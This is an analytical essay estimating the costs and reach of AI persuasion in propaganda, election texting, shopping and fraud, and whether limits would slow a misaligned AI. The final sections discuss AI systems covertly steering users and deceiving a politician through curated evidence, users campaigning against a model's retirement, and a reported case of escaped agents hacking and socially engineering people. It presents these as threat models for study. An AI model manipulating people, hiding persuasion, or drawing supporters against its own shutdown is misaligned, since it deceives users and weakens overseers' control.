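The first careful estimates of how much AI would save propagandists were for written posts. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used press reports on Russian troll operations, which paid workers between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected roughly 5 to 25 posts an hour. It estimated that a human-written post cost 44 cents on average. GPT-4 could write one for about a quarter of a cent.

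Musser did not expect most propagandists to let a 2023 model post unsupervised, so he also modelled a team in which a person checks the model's drafts. Suppose the person checks drafts α times as fast as they write posts, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable. Because computing costs so little, the team is cheaper than a human writer when α is greater than roughly 1/*p*. Someone who checks five times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in five is usable. With a very reliable model, the saving reached about 70 per cent.

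The 70 per cent applies only to the cost of writing, and cheaper writing does not reduce an operation's other costs. Musser points out that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding channels for their posts than on the text. The Internet Research Agency also allegedly rented servers in the United States, used stolen identities to open accounts, bought political advertisements and paid real Americans to stage rallies.

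### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, following John Zaller's 1992 work. A voter first has to receive a message, by coming across it and giving it attention, and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay participants to sit through the conversation, whereas a campaign has to find people who will listen.

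Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They began with two survey experiments on more than 10,000 people, in which older Claude models did about as well as campaign videos. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained after five weeks. If that effect held outside the survey, a campaign would gain about one supporter for every 20 people it talked to.

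To measure the cost of recruiting people, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta that invited them to chat with the bot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message, or $3.63 per conversation. Computing added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68. At a persuasion rate of 5%, that comes to $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people do paid surveys, lowered it to $48.

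Chen and colleagues used YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip to represent ordinary campaigning. Campaign professionals told them these cost about $50 per thousand viewings, or 5 cents each. People watch an advertisement less closely at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent. This reduces the 5 points to 0.05, or one new supporter per 2,000 viewings, for $100.

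The comparison of $48–$74 with $100 depends heavily on that choice, because the researchers assumed that the chatbot's whole survey effect would persist outside the survey. If an advertisement kept 14 per cent of its survey effect, the experts' median, it would persuade a voter for about $7, and the chatbot would cost seven to ten times as much. Some difference in treatment is fair, since a person who types a reply is at least paying attention, while an advertisement may play with nobody watching. But for the chatbot to be cheaper, the share of its effect that survives outside the survey would have to be about 50 to 75 times the advertisement's share. In surveys, newer models have been more persuasive than advertisements, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 on the two issues that researchers later retested, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

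Chen and colleagues also doubted that a campaign could find enough listeners. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign would gain 5,500 votes if all of them talked to the bot. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes if 1 per cent of them talked to the bot, or 294,000 if 14 per cent did.

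Campaigns that text voters have also had few replies. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate sent messages from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million people, and just over 10,000 responded, as Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot* (2026). The texting firm Vector Political said that 2.5 million texts had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations (Javaid, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026). Both rates are about one in a hundred. The Working Families Party's canvassers and callers had a rate of about one in 26, though knocking on a door takes far more labour than sending a text. Tappin expects the willing audience to stay small, because many more people will watch a 30-second advertisement than discuss politics with a chatbot for five or ten minutes.

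### What one conversation costs

Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert persuaders provides most of the figures for a direct cost comparison, whereas YouTube advertisements are a poor guide to the price of a human conversation. The contest's 14-minute conversations had a median of six turns. They paid random laypeople £12 an hour to persuade, elite debaters £30 and professional canvassers £140, before bonuses. The canvassers' rate was a fee for taking part in a study, and a campaign would presumably pay them much less.

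The AI wrote about 1,760 words over six turns of 294 words each. Chen and colleagues' chatbot wrote about 280 words for 5 cents of computing. At that rate, which dates from early 2025, the longer conversation would cost about 31 cents, or roughly 25p at an assumed $1.30 to the pound.

Getting someone to listen also costs money. Participants in the contest received about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes. The Meta advertisements cost almost the same, at $3.63 (about £2.80) per person, but that was for someone who typed only one message and might have left after a minute.

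| Persuader | Cost of the persuader | Cost with the listener | Multiple of AI's cost, without the listener | Multiple of AI's cost, with the listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | £0.25 | £3.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Layperson at £12 an hour | £2.80 | £5.60 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Elite debater at £30 an hour | £7.00 | £9.80 | 28 | 3.2 |
| Canvasser at £140 an hour | £32.67 | £35.47 | 131 | 12 |

If a current model cost three times the assumed rate, the AI conversation would cost £3.55 and a layperson's would still cost 1.6 times as much. Idle time could affect the comparison more than the model's price. Canvassers are paid while they walk between empty houses, whereas an AI system waits for replies at almost no cost. If each conversation took 25 failed attempts of one minute each, a canvasser earning £12 an hour would cost an extra £5 per conversation.

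The table also leaves out how persuasive each persuader was. The AI moved opinions almost three times as far as the random laypeople did, so each point of opinion change cost about a fifth as much with AI, including the cost of the listener. A campaign with £100,000 that lost access to AI could pay for about 18,000 conversations with laypeople instead of 33,000 with a model, and it would keep about a fifth of its influence. A limit would look quite effective against a campaign whose only alternative was to hire laypeople.

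But most campaigns could buy advertisements. If the experts' median guess about advertising is roughly right, they would lose little by switching and might even gain. A limit is therefore most effective against persuaders who need a conversation rather than a broadcast.

### Who gains most from cheap persuasion

Some of the persuaders who gain most from AI are short of staff. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that he was "personally pretty against AI", yet his team used chatbots to text voters. Deseret News (2026) reported that Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, used chatbots to organise volunteers when he ran against the party establishment. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. If AI persuasion were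 limited, these groups could not hire people instead as easily as a campaign with $4 million for canvassers.

AI helps foreign propagandists because they no longer need staff who can pass as natives. The Internet Research Agency called its American department the "translator project", and two of the people later indicted travelled to the United States in 2014 to collect intelligence. The co-founder of Convos, the firm behind the Wisconsin assistant, told Javaid that its chatbot replies within 30 seconds "in any language".

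Savings on wages account for less of what a troll operation gains from using AI. At the troll operations' pay, 14 minutes of a worker's time costs between 33 cents and $2.22, and the low end is barely more than the AI's 31 cents. Having fewer employees also lowers the risk that one of them will talk about the work. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) lists the risk of hiring real people among the reasons a propagandist might prefer a model. A man who had worked for the Internet Research Agency described the job to a Russian television channel under a pseudonym, and a reporter from the news site *Fontanka* got a job offer from an operation apparently linked to the agency.

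Cheap conversation is most valuable in schemes that need many hours with each target. Suppose a fraudster has to exchange messages with a victim for 20 hours before asking for money. A worker at £12 an hour would cost £240, while the model would cost about £21. Including the one-time £2.80 cost of finding the victim, the human is about ten times as expensive, compared with less than twice as expensive for a single 14-minute chat. A fraud ring that pays workers $3 an hour would save only about half by using the model. But it could run thousands of these conversations without finding and supervising thousands of workers, and Hackenburg and colleagues name scams among the activities that a shortage of workers has held back.

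### Whether falling prices will change the comparison

The market behind these figures is changing quickly. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI arguments that used personal details and invented statistics, notes that capable models keep getting cheaper because computing is becoming more efficient. Chen and colleagues warn that new models and wider use could change their assessment dramatically.

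Musser's estimate of a 70 per cent saving is already out of date because it assumed that a person checks every post. A Republican strategist told Javaid that in political texting in 2026, a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over when the voter replies. On Musser's figures, using AI without a checker cuts the cost of a post from 44 cents to about 1 cent, a saving of 98 per cent.

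The same reasoning is much weaker for short conversations with strangers, because the model is already a small part of the cost. If computing became free, the 14-minute conversation would cost £2.80 instead of £3.05, a fall of 8 per cent, while the long fraud would lose almost all its remaining cost. For cheap persuasion to transform elections, the cost of getting people's attention would also have to fall.

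Getting people's attention could become cheaper if they bring their questions to chatbots unprompted, because nobody has to pay to recruit them. A firm working for the Democratic-aligned agency Orchestra estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics every week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. But a campaign cannot simply take over these conversations, so the advantage goes first to the companies that run the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could favor one side in a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

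For everyone else, getting people's attention may become more expensive. Americans received an estimated 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone, according to Washingtonian (2024). Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters now ignore these texts and that Apple has added filters that keep some out of the main inbox. Jessica Alter, who chairs the Democratic-leaning group Tech for Campaigns, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Chatbots that make each reply almost free give campaigns a reason to send more first messages, which could make people harder to reach.

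## Estimating how much mass influence a limit would prevent

The total influence of a persuasion campaign is the product of four numbers: how many people it reaches, what share engage, how far it moves those who do, and how much of that movement lasts until it matters, such as on polling day.

influence = reach × engagement × effect × persistence

In an invented example, a campaign reaches 100,000 people and 2 per cent of them talk to its AI system. The conversation changes the minds of 10 per cent of those, and half of the changes last, so the campaign gains 100 people. It would gain 200 if the system were twice as persuasive or if 4 per cent of people talked to it.

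Researchers pay participants to listen, so laboratory studies measure only how much AI persuades people who listen, though some teams check later whether the effect lasted. AI can therefore beat expert persuaders in an experiment and still change few minds outside it. A limit that halved the effect on each listener would halve the total influence, whatever its size, but would prevent little harm if that total were small.

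### How far a conversation moves voters

David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues measured the effect of AI persuasion during real election campaigns in a 2025 *Nature* study. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted for about six minutes with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts the effect at roughly four times that of the average political advertisement from the 2016 and 2020 elections.

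The models moved people by about 10 points before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. A smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics produced shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points, as Smithsonian magazine reported in *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, and presumably far fewer had a firm view on psychedelics, which may explain much of the difference. If it does, AI persuasion is a bigger concern for ballot measures, primaries and local offices than for the presidency.

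PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes trials with smaller effects. Opposing arguments moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and interactive chats did no better than one generic message. That conflicts with the *Science* experiments, where conversation had a clear advantage. If the PsyPost result is more typical, a campaign that lost its chatbot could publish the generic message and lose very little influence.

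### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All of these participants had agreed to a persuasive conversation. Joshua Kalla, one of the political scientists who estimated what a persuaded voter costs, tested a chatbot that had to wait for its topic to come up naturally. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group got a custom-built chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the policy came up. Another got the same sort of chatbot without those instructions. The third got the chatbot without secret instructions and then, at the end, had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

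Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, secret persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

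The effect may have been small because arguments that a chatbot slips into conversations about other things don't persuade people. Or people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so it had few chances to persuade them. In that case, secret persuasion could have a larger effect on subjects that people raise every day.

An experiment on writing tools gives some support to the explanation about openings. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes how researchers asked 1,485 people to write a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some of them saw suggestions favouring the tests, which they could accept by pressing a key. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, now an old and weak model, but these writers' opinions still moved in favour of the tests. The subject came up every time because it was the assignment. The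 writers also put the argument under their own names, which may have had a separate effect.

The 1-point figure is also imprecise. If Kalla's groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand members, which makes an effect of 0.034 standard deviations hard to distinguish from zero or from an effect twice as large.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterms of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 per cent of the advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Most of the growth came late. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) found 33 advertisements and about $20 million in spending in May, then 164 advertisements and just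 under $80 million by early September. Spending had reached $137 million by 21 October (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

The true total is higher because the Wesleyan Media Project can miss AI advertisements. It finds them through news reports, disclaimers and staff checks for AI visuals, but no federal rule requires a disclaimer. As of September, 78 per cent of the AI advertising spending it had identified was on advertisements without one.

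Republicans then lost heavily. The defeat is poor evidence about the advertisements' effect, because nobody knows whether Republicans would have lost by more without them. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a better argument from the polls. If AI messages had been changing minds, he reasons, voters should have swung late towards the party that sent most of them, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. In fact the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, which makes a large late swing from AI advertising unlikely. A small one is still possible, because pollsters can be off by four points for many other reasons,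 such as misjudging who will vote, and an effect of half a point would be undetectable within that error. The polling error also wouldn't reveal persuasion that happened in the summer, because later polls would already have picked it up.

Either way, the advertisements provide little evidence about AI conversation. A video with AI-generated pictures reaches people like any other video and cannot respond to viewers. Using AI mainly changes the cost of making it.

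Text messages are closer to what the laboratories tested. The campaigns that CBS News described gave a model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day. According to Tadepalli's summary, one campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Other texting campaigns in 2026 had reply rates of about 1 per cent.

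Leading AI companies' limits on political use did not keep AI out of these elections. According to a *Washington Post* count that Slashdot quoted in *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Their campaigns may have used the subscriptions for scheduling and spreadsheets rather than persuasion.

### What a million texts would achieve

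The table gives a rough calculation using the reply rates from that campaign and the effect from Kalla's open conversation. For persistence, it uses Chen and colleagues' first survey experiment, where about 5 of the original 13 points remained after five weeks.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive a text | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who reply (1.7 per cent) | 17,000 | 17,000 |
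| People who stay for an hour or more (10 to 20 per cent of repliers) | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Net change on a yes-or-no policy question (21 points) | 357 | 714 |
| Change that remains after five weeks | 137 | 275 |

The campaign changes the answers of fewer than one recipient in a thousand. Counting only people who stay for an hour is strict, because the laboratory conversations lasted six to 14 minutes. If everyone who replied had the full laboratory conversation, including those who asked the campaign to stop, the total would be 3,570 at first and about 1,370 after five weeks. These totals are close to the maximum possible at this reply rate.

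The figures should be lower for votes than for policy opinions. If a shift of 3.9 points on a scale meant 3.9 changed votes per hundred conversations, which it does not, the million texts would change between 66 and 133 votes in an American presidential race.

If a limit forced a campaign to replace its model with ordinary paid workers on the same budget, the campaign would keep about a fifth of its influence. The limit would therefore prevent roughly 290 to 570 of the changed answers in the table, and fewer if the campaign spent the money on advertisements that worked better than the workers did.

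### When people bring the question themselves

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recommendation is already giving it their attention, which is hard to get with a texting campaign. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much influence that attention allows. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real Kindle catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the readers. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

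| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

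Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so the search page barely affected their choices, while the persuasive chatbot affected them a great deal. Warning people in advance had no statistically significant effect on what they chose. The five models did about equally well. (The last column shows what share of the books a reader named as promoted really were, with readers who noticed no promotion counted as zero.)

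If a million shoppers behaved like these readers, the chatbot instructed to persuade would redirect 388,000 more of them than the search page would, and the secretive chatbot would redirect 183,000 more. A million campaign texts change a few hundred answers. The effect was larger in the bookshop mainly because everyone there engaged, but the choice was also easier to influence. Few people have a settled opinion about which of several unfamiliar novels to read, and the chatbot selected which ones they saw.

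The harm to each reader was small. Salvi and colleagues let everyone swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as the rest. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer of them wanted to keep their choice. A chatbot that steered people towards a bad pension could do far more damage, though people may also choose a pension more carefully than a novel.

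*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the Google DeepMind experiments that King summarised. The nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, and their topics included money and health. The model favoured one side, and so did the information on the cards that the comparison group turned over. The experiments therefore measured what the model added to something like a one-sided leaflet, which is closer to what a limit could prevent than a comparison with a neutral chat would be.

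After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the cards, participants took two tests of behaviour, a commitment in principle and one involving money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour. It did worse on health than on public policy or finance, and results differed between countries. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. So a developer who trained a model to use half as many of these tactics could not assume that its influence would halve.

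### Scams and influence operations

Low engagement protects elections much better than it protects people from fraud, because an election campaign needs to change thousands of minds, while a fraudster can make a living from a few dozen victims. Suppose a fraudster sends a million texts and gets the same 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations as the campaign. He keeps each one going for 20 hours, and one person in a hundred loses £5,000 (both figures are invented). That makes 17 to 34 victims, who lose £85,000 to £170,000 between them.

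At the earlier estimate of £21 for 20 hours of conversation, an AI system would cost the fraudster £36,000 to £71,000, not counting the cost of the texts themselves. Staff at £12 an hour would cost him £408,000 to £816,000, far more than he could steal. With workers at $3 an hour he would roughly break even. In this example the fraud is clearly profitable only with AI, so nearly all of the harm would not happen without it, and a limit that he could not get round would prevent that harm.

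Evidence of how often people use AI for mass influence is much weaker than the evidence from experiments. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) review of its own research, cites reports from the past year that state-linked actors used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. Other reports describe extremist groups that used AI to recruit on a larger scale, and influence operations that used it to produce content quickly in many languages. AISI cautions that such examples do not show how effective the influence was. Experiments do not fill this gap, because no ethics board would let researchers cause harms such as taking participants' savings.

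Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operators in Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere who used ChatGPT for influence operations. The first report covered five operations. OpenAI rated them on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none got past level 2. Tadepalli notes that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The more recent reporting that AISI cites is about working faster and in more languages, which makes content easier to produce but does not bring it an audience.

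The ratings deserve some weight, because the operators were determined and willing to lie. But OpenAI's first report describes the models of 2024, which were about as persuasive as ordinary people, and operations that mostly posted text instead of holding conversations. It also covers only operations that OpenAI caught. A large audience may make an operation easier to notice, but an operation may also have gained a large audience because its operators were good at hiding.

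### Whether low engagement will last

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Tadepalli and Simon (2026) accept the laboratory results but expect them to have little effect on politics. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli adds that experiments attract people who don't hold their beliefs very strongly and let the AI write long, coherent paragraphs for readers who trust it by default. Outside the laboratory, a canvasser has little time to get someone's attention.

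The midterm reply rates support them, at least for unsolicited messages from strangers. Their argument is weaker when people choose to consult a chatbot, as more do every year. Between 30 and 45 per cent of American consumers already use generative AI to research products, according to figures that Salvi and colleagues cite. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) points out that people also turn to chatbots for life advice and emotional support, and can easily forget that the companies behind them want to make a profit.

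People may also resist a chatbot less than they would resist a person. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed in advance and saw no point in trying to change it. This effect applies only once a conversation has begun, so it would not help a campaign whose texts nobody answers.

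Influence through everyday use would also differ from the persuasion tested in most experiments. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that someone might ask a chatbot about dinner and hear that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Kalla's secret persuader used similar openings and moved people by 1 point in eight weeks.

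An effect of one percentage point is small, but it applies to everyone who uses the chatbot. The true effect may be zero, but if the estimate is right, a chatbot with a million users in a state could change 10,000 answers on a policy question in two months, 14 to 28 times as many as a million texts would. Few could do this besides the company that runs the chatbot and anyone who can tamper with its instructions. Checking the company's hidden instructions would address this danger directly, while making models less persuasive would reduce it only indirectly.

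Users probably would not notice secret AI persuasion, judging by the bookshop, where readers who used the secretive chatbot scored 9.5 per cent at spotting the promoted books. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed AI accounts that researchers had run on Reddit, without telling the other users, in a field experiment they later abandoned. The other users found out only when the researchers disclosed it. People who had changed their minds after talking to such an account would not have known to report it, so Tadepalli's question whether anyone has seen AI persuasion work on the internet carries less weight than it seems to. Polls and election results would still eventually reveal a shift of 5 or 10 points, even if nobody could find the cause, and so far they show no sign of one. But secret persuasion that shifts results by a single point could be happening now without being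 detectable in either.

A shift much smaller than a percentage point can decide a close vote. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. At 66 to 133 changed votes per million texts, a campaign that texted all of those voters in the last days would have changed between 400 and 800 votes. Each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two, so that would have been enough to reverse the result if the other side had not done the same. In 2026 both parties used AI. A limit would prevent such a reversal only if it stopped the side that was ahead in using AI, and very few races end within a thousand votes or so.

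## Estimating the protection against misaligned AI systems

Besides reducing misuse by fraudsters and campaigns, a limit might make it harder for a misaligned system to escape human control. That argument needs five claims to hold:

1. A misaligned system would at first need people to act for it.
2. It could win them over by persuasion.
3. AI persuasion may soon exceed that of the best humans.
4. A limit would make the system noticeably less persuasive.
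5. The limit would apply to the systems that could do the harm, including those that developers use only inside their own laboratories.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, gave an early and detailed account of the danger, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She thought persuasion, as a problem separate from misalignment, was perhaps a tenth as serious as the standard scenarios in which AI systems seek power. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, considers persuasion one of the most important capabilities to worry about and key to many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover.

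### Whether a misaligned system would need people

AI systems still depend on people to pay for their computers, give them access to other systems, and build and repair equipment. Tadepalli describes the worry that an AI could convince humans to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical system that backs several ambitious people at once and gives more help to those who make progress. It cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon as examples of ambitious people who took power without superhuman help.

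But a system good enough at AI research might not need recruits, because it could build more capable successors and find quicker routes to power. Linch expects quicker routes in the essay itself. Linch wrote most of the December article before a run of news about AI speeding up AI research, then added a note that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated research. In the same note, Linch leans towards a pause in AI development as the greater priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence.

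Automated research would not immediately make people irrelevant. They could still switch off a misaligned system or refuse it computing power, so it would gain from convincing them that nothing was wrong. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a very persuasive system would do with its influence if it still needed humans to run civilisation. Another replied that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and then take over, a plan that depends more on false reassurance than on gaining followers.

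Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that in July, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI hacked other companies, and that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the agents socially engineered people instead.

### Whether persuasion would win them over

Barnes argues that our ancestors lived among people who stood to gain by manipulating them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what somebody does. She also points out that only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. In Kalla's experiment, a chatbot argued secretly for eight weeks and moved answers by 1 percentage point. This suggests that people are hard to persuade even when they use the chatbot regularly.

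People might trust a misaligned assistant far more than Kalla's chatbot, though, because it would have been right so often. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical politician who once ignored his AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, which cost his state $40 million in repairs. Later the adviser tells him that a longtime human aide is undermining him. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to confirm this, but the same AI shaped them all. The politician has no special reason to doubt the claim, since so many of the AI's other surprising claims turned out to be true. The AI may not have to lie much, because it also chooses which evidence he sees.

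Governments are adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. But politicians have always had advisers with private agendas, and those advisers have rivals who contradict them. The story of the politician is convincing because one AI, or several that collude, shapes nearly everything he reads. It would be much less convincing if his staff used competing systems and he still talked to people outside the office. The essay accepts that a second AI might expose the lie if it was inclined to and somebody had given it the means to check.

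### Users who campaigned for a chatbot

People have already organised on behalf of a chatbot. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts by only 381 accounts from nine days of the first protest. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 per cent described depending on it, for example for work. Lai also found that anger at losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a shared protest, although the data can show only an association.

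Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for eight months and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 31 per cent the way it talked and the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. (A post could give two reasons.)

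The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI withdrew the model. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that a supporter had asked OpenAI in October to publish GPT-4o's parameters, which would have made it an open-weight model.

A misaligned system trying to survive would benefit if its users campaigned against its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, and who regarded the attachment itself as a safety concern. But Lai and Wu studied users' posts, not their conversations with GPT-4o, so their work cannot show that the model urged anyone to campaign, let alone that it had a plan.

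People also campaign to keep product features they find useful. A petition from November 2026, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, cites practical, professional, educational and accessibility needs. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the model's retirement the same month, fans complained that its replacement was worse. Some of GPT-4o's supporters surely also wanted to keep it because they found it useful.

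The protest shows that users can become attached enough to a model to pressure its developer, and that a developer may give way. But the pressure may also achieve little, since OpenAI went ahead with the retirement in February 2026 even though posting peaked around then.

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes cases closer to recruitment, in which chatbot "personas" convinced users to promote certain interests, including the creation of more such personas. A commenter on the post suggested that these users may have believed they were helping a fellow sentient being in trouble, which would make them misguided altruists rather than victims of a parasite. Their motive matters less to the recruitment argument than the fact that they acted for the chatbot. But a collection of cases cannot show how common this is, or how much the users would have done without encouragement.

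### How far AI could exceed the best human persuaders

Linch sorts persuasive ability into four tiers, from lowest to highest: the median human, the median professional at their own job (such as a salesperson making a sale), the human peak (such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political conversation or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy), and superhuman. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than the human peak in several important respects, but would not need magic words or hypnosis.

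In October 2026 Linch rated AI's persuasive ability between that of the median human and the median professional. The December article keeps that rating for the real world, but rates the models of mid-2026 between expert and peak human in the laboratory. The ratings differ because Linch defines persuasion broadly, including long relationships, social engineering and building movements, while laboratories mostly test single conversations. Linch also notes that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI at about the usual rate for office work. If AI could already do much of a professional persuader's job, these industries should have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers did.

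Experiments may also understate what models can do, because researchers usually stop the models from behaving badly. In an OpenAI test, raters put GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from a Reddit forum. When researchers secretly ran GPT-4o on that forum, with accounts that lied about who they were, it reached the 98th percentile. Dishonesty may explain only part of the difference, because OpenAI measured how good the arguments seemed, while the Reddit researchers measured whether they changed people's minds.

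Barnes explained in 2021 why persuasion should be easy to train. A developer can pay people to chat with a model, then ask them what they believe. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a model to explain things correctly is harder, because an expert has to check each explanation.

She defined three levels of ability and estimated how likely each was to become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods:

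| Ability | What it would mean | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | About half of people, warned that the AI may lie, still come to trust it over other sources for the next few days | 15% |
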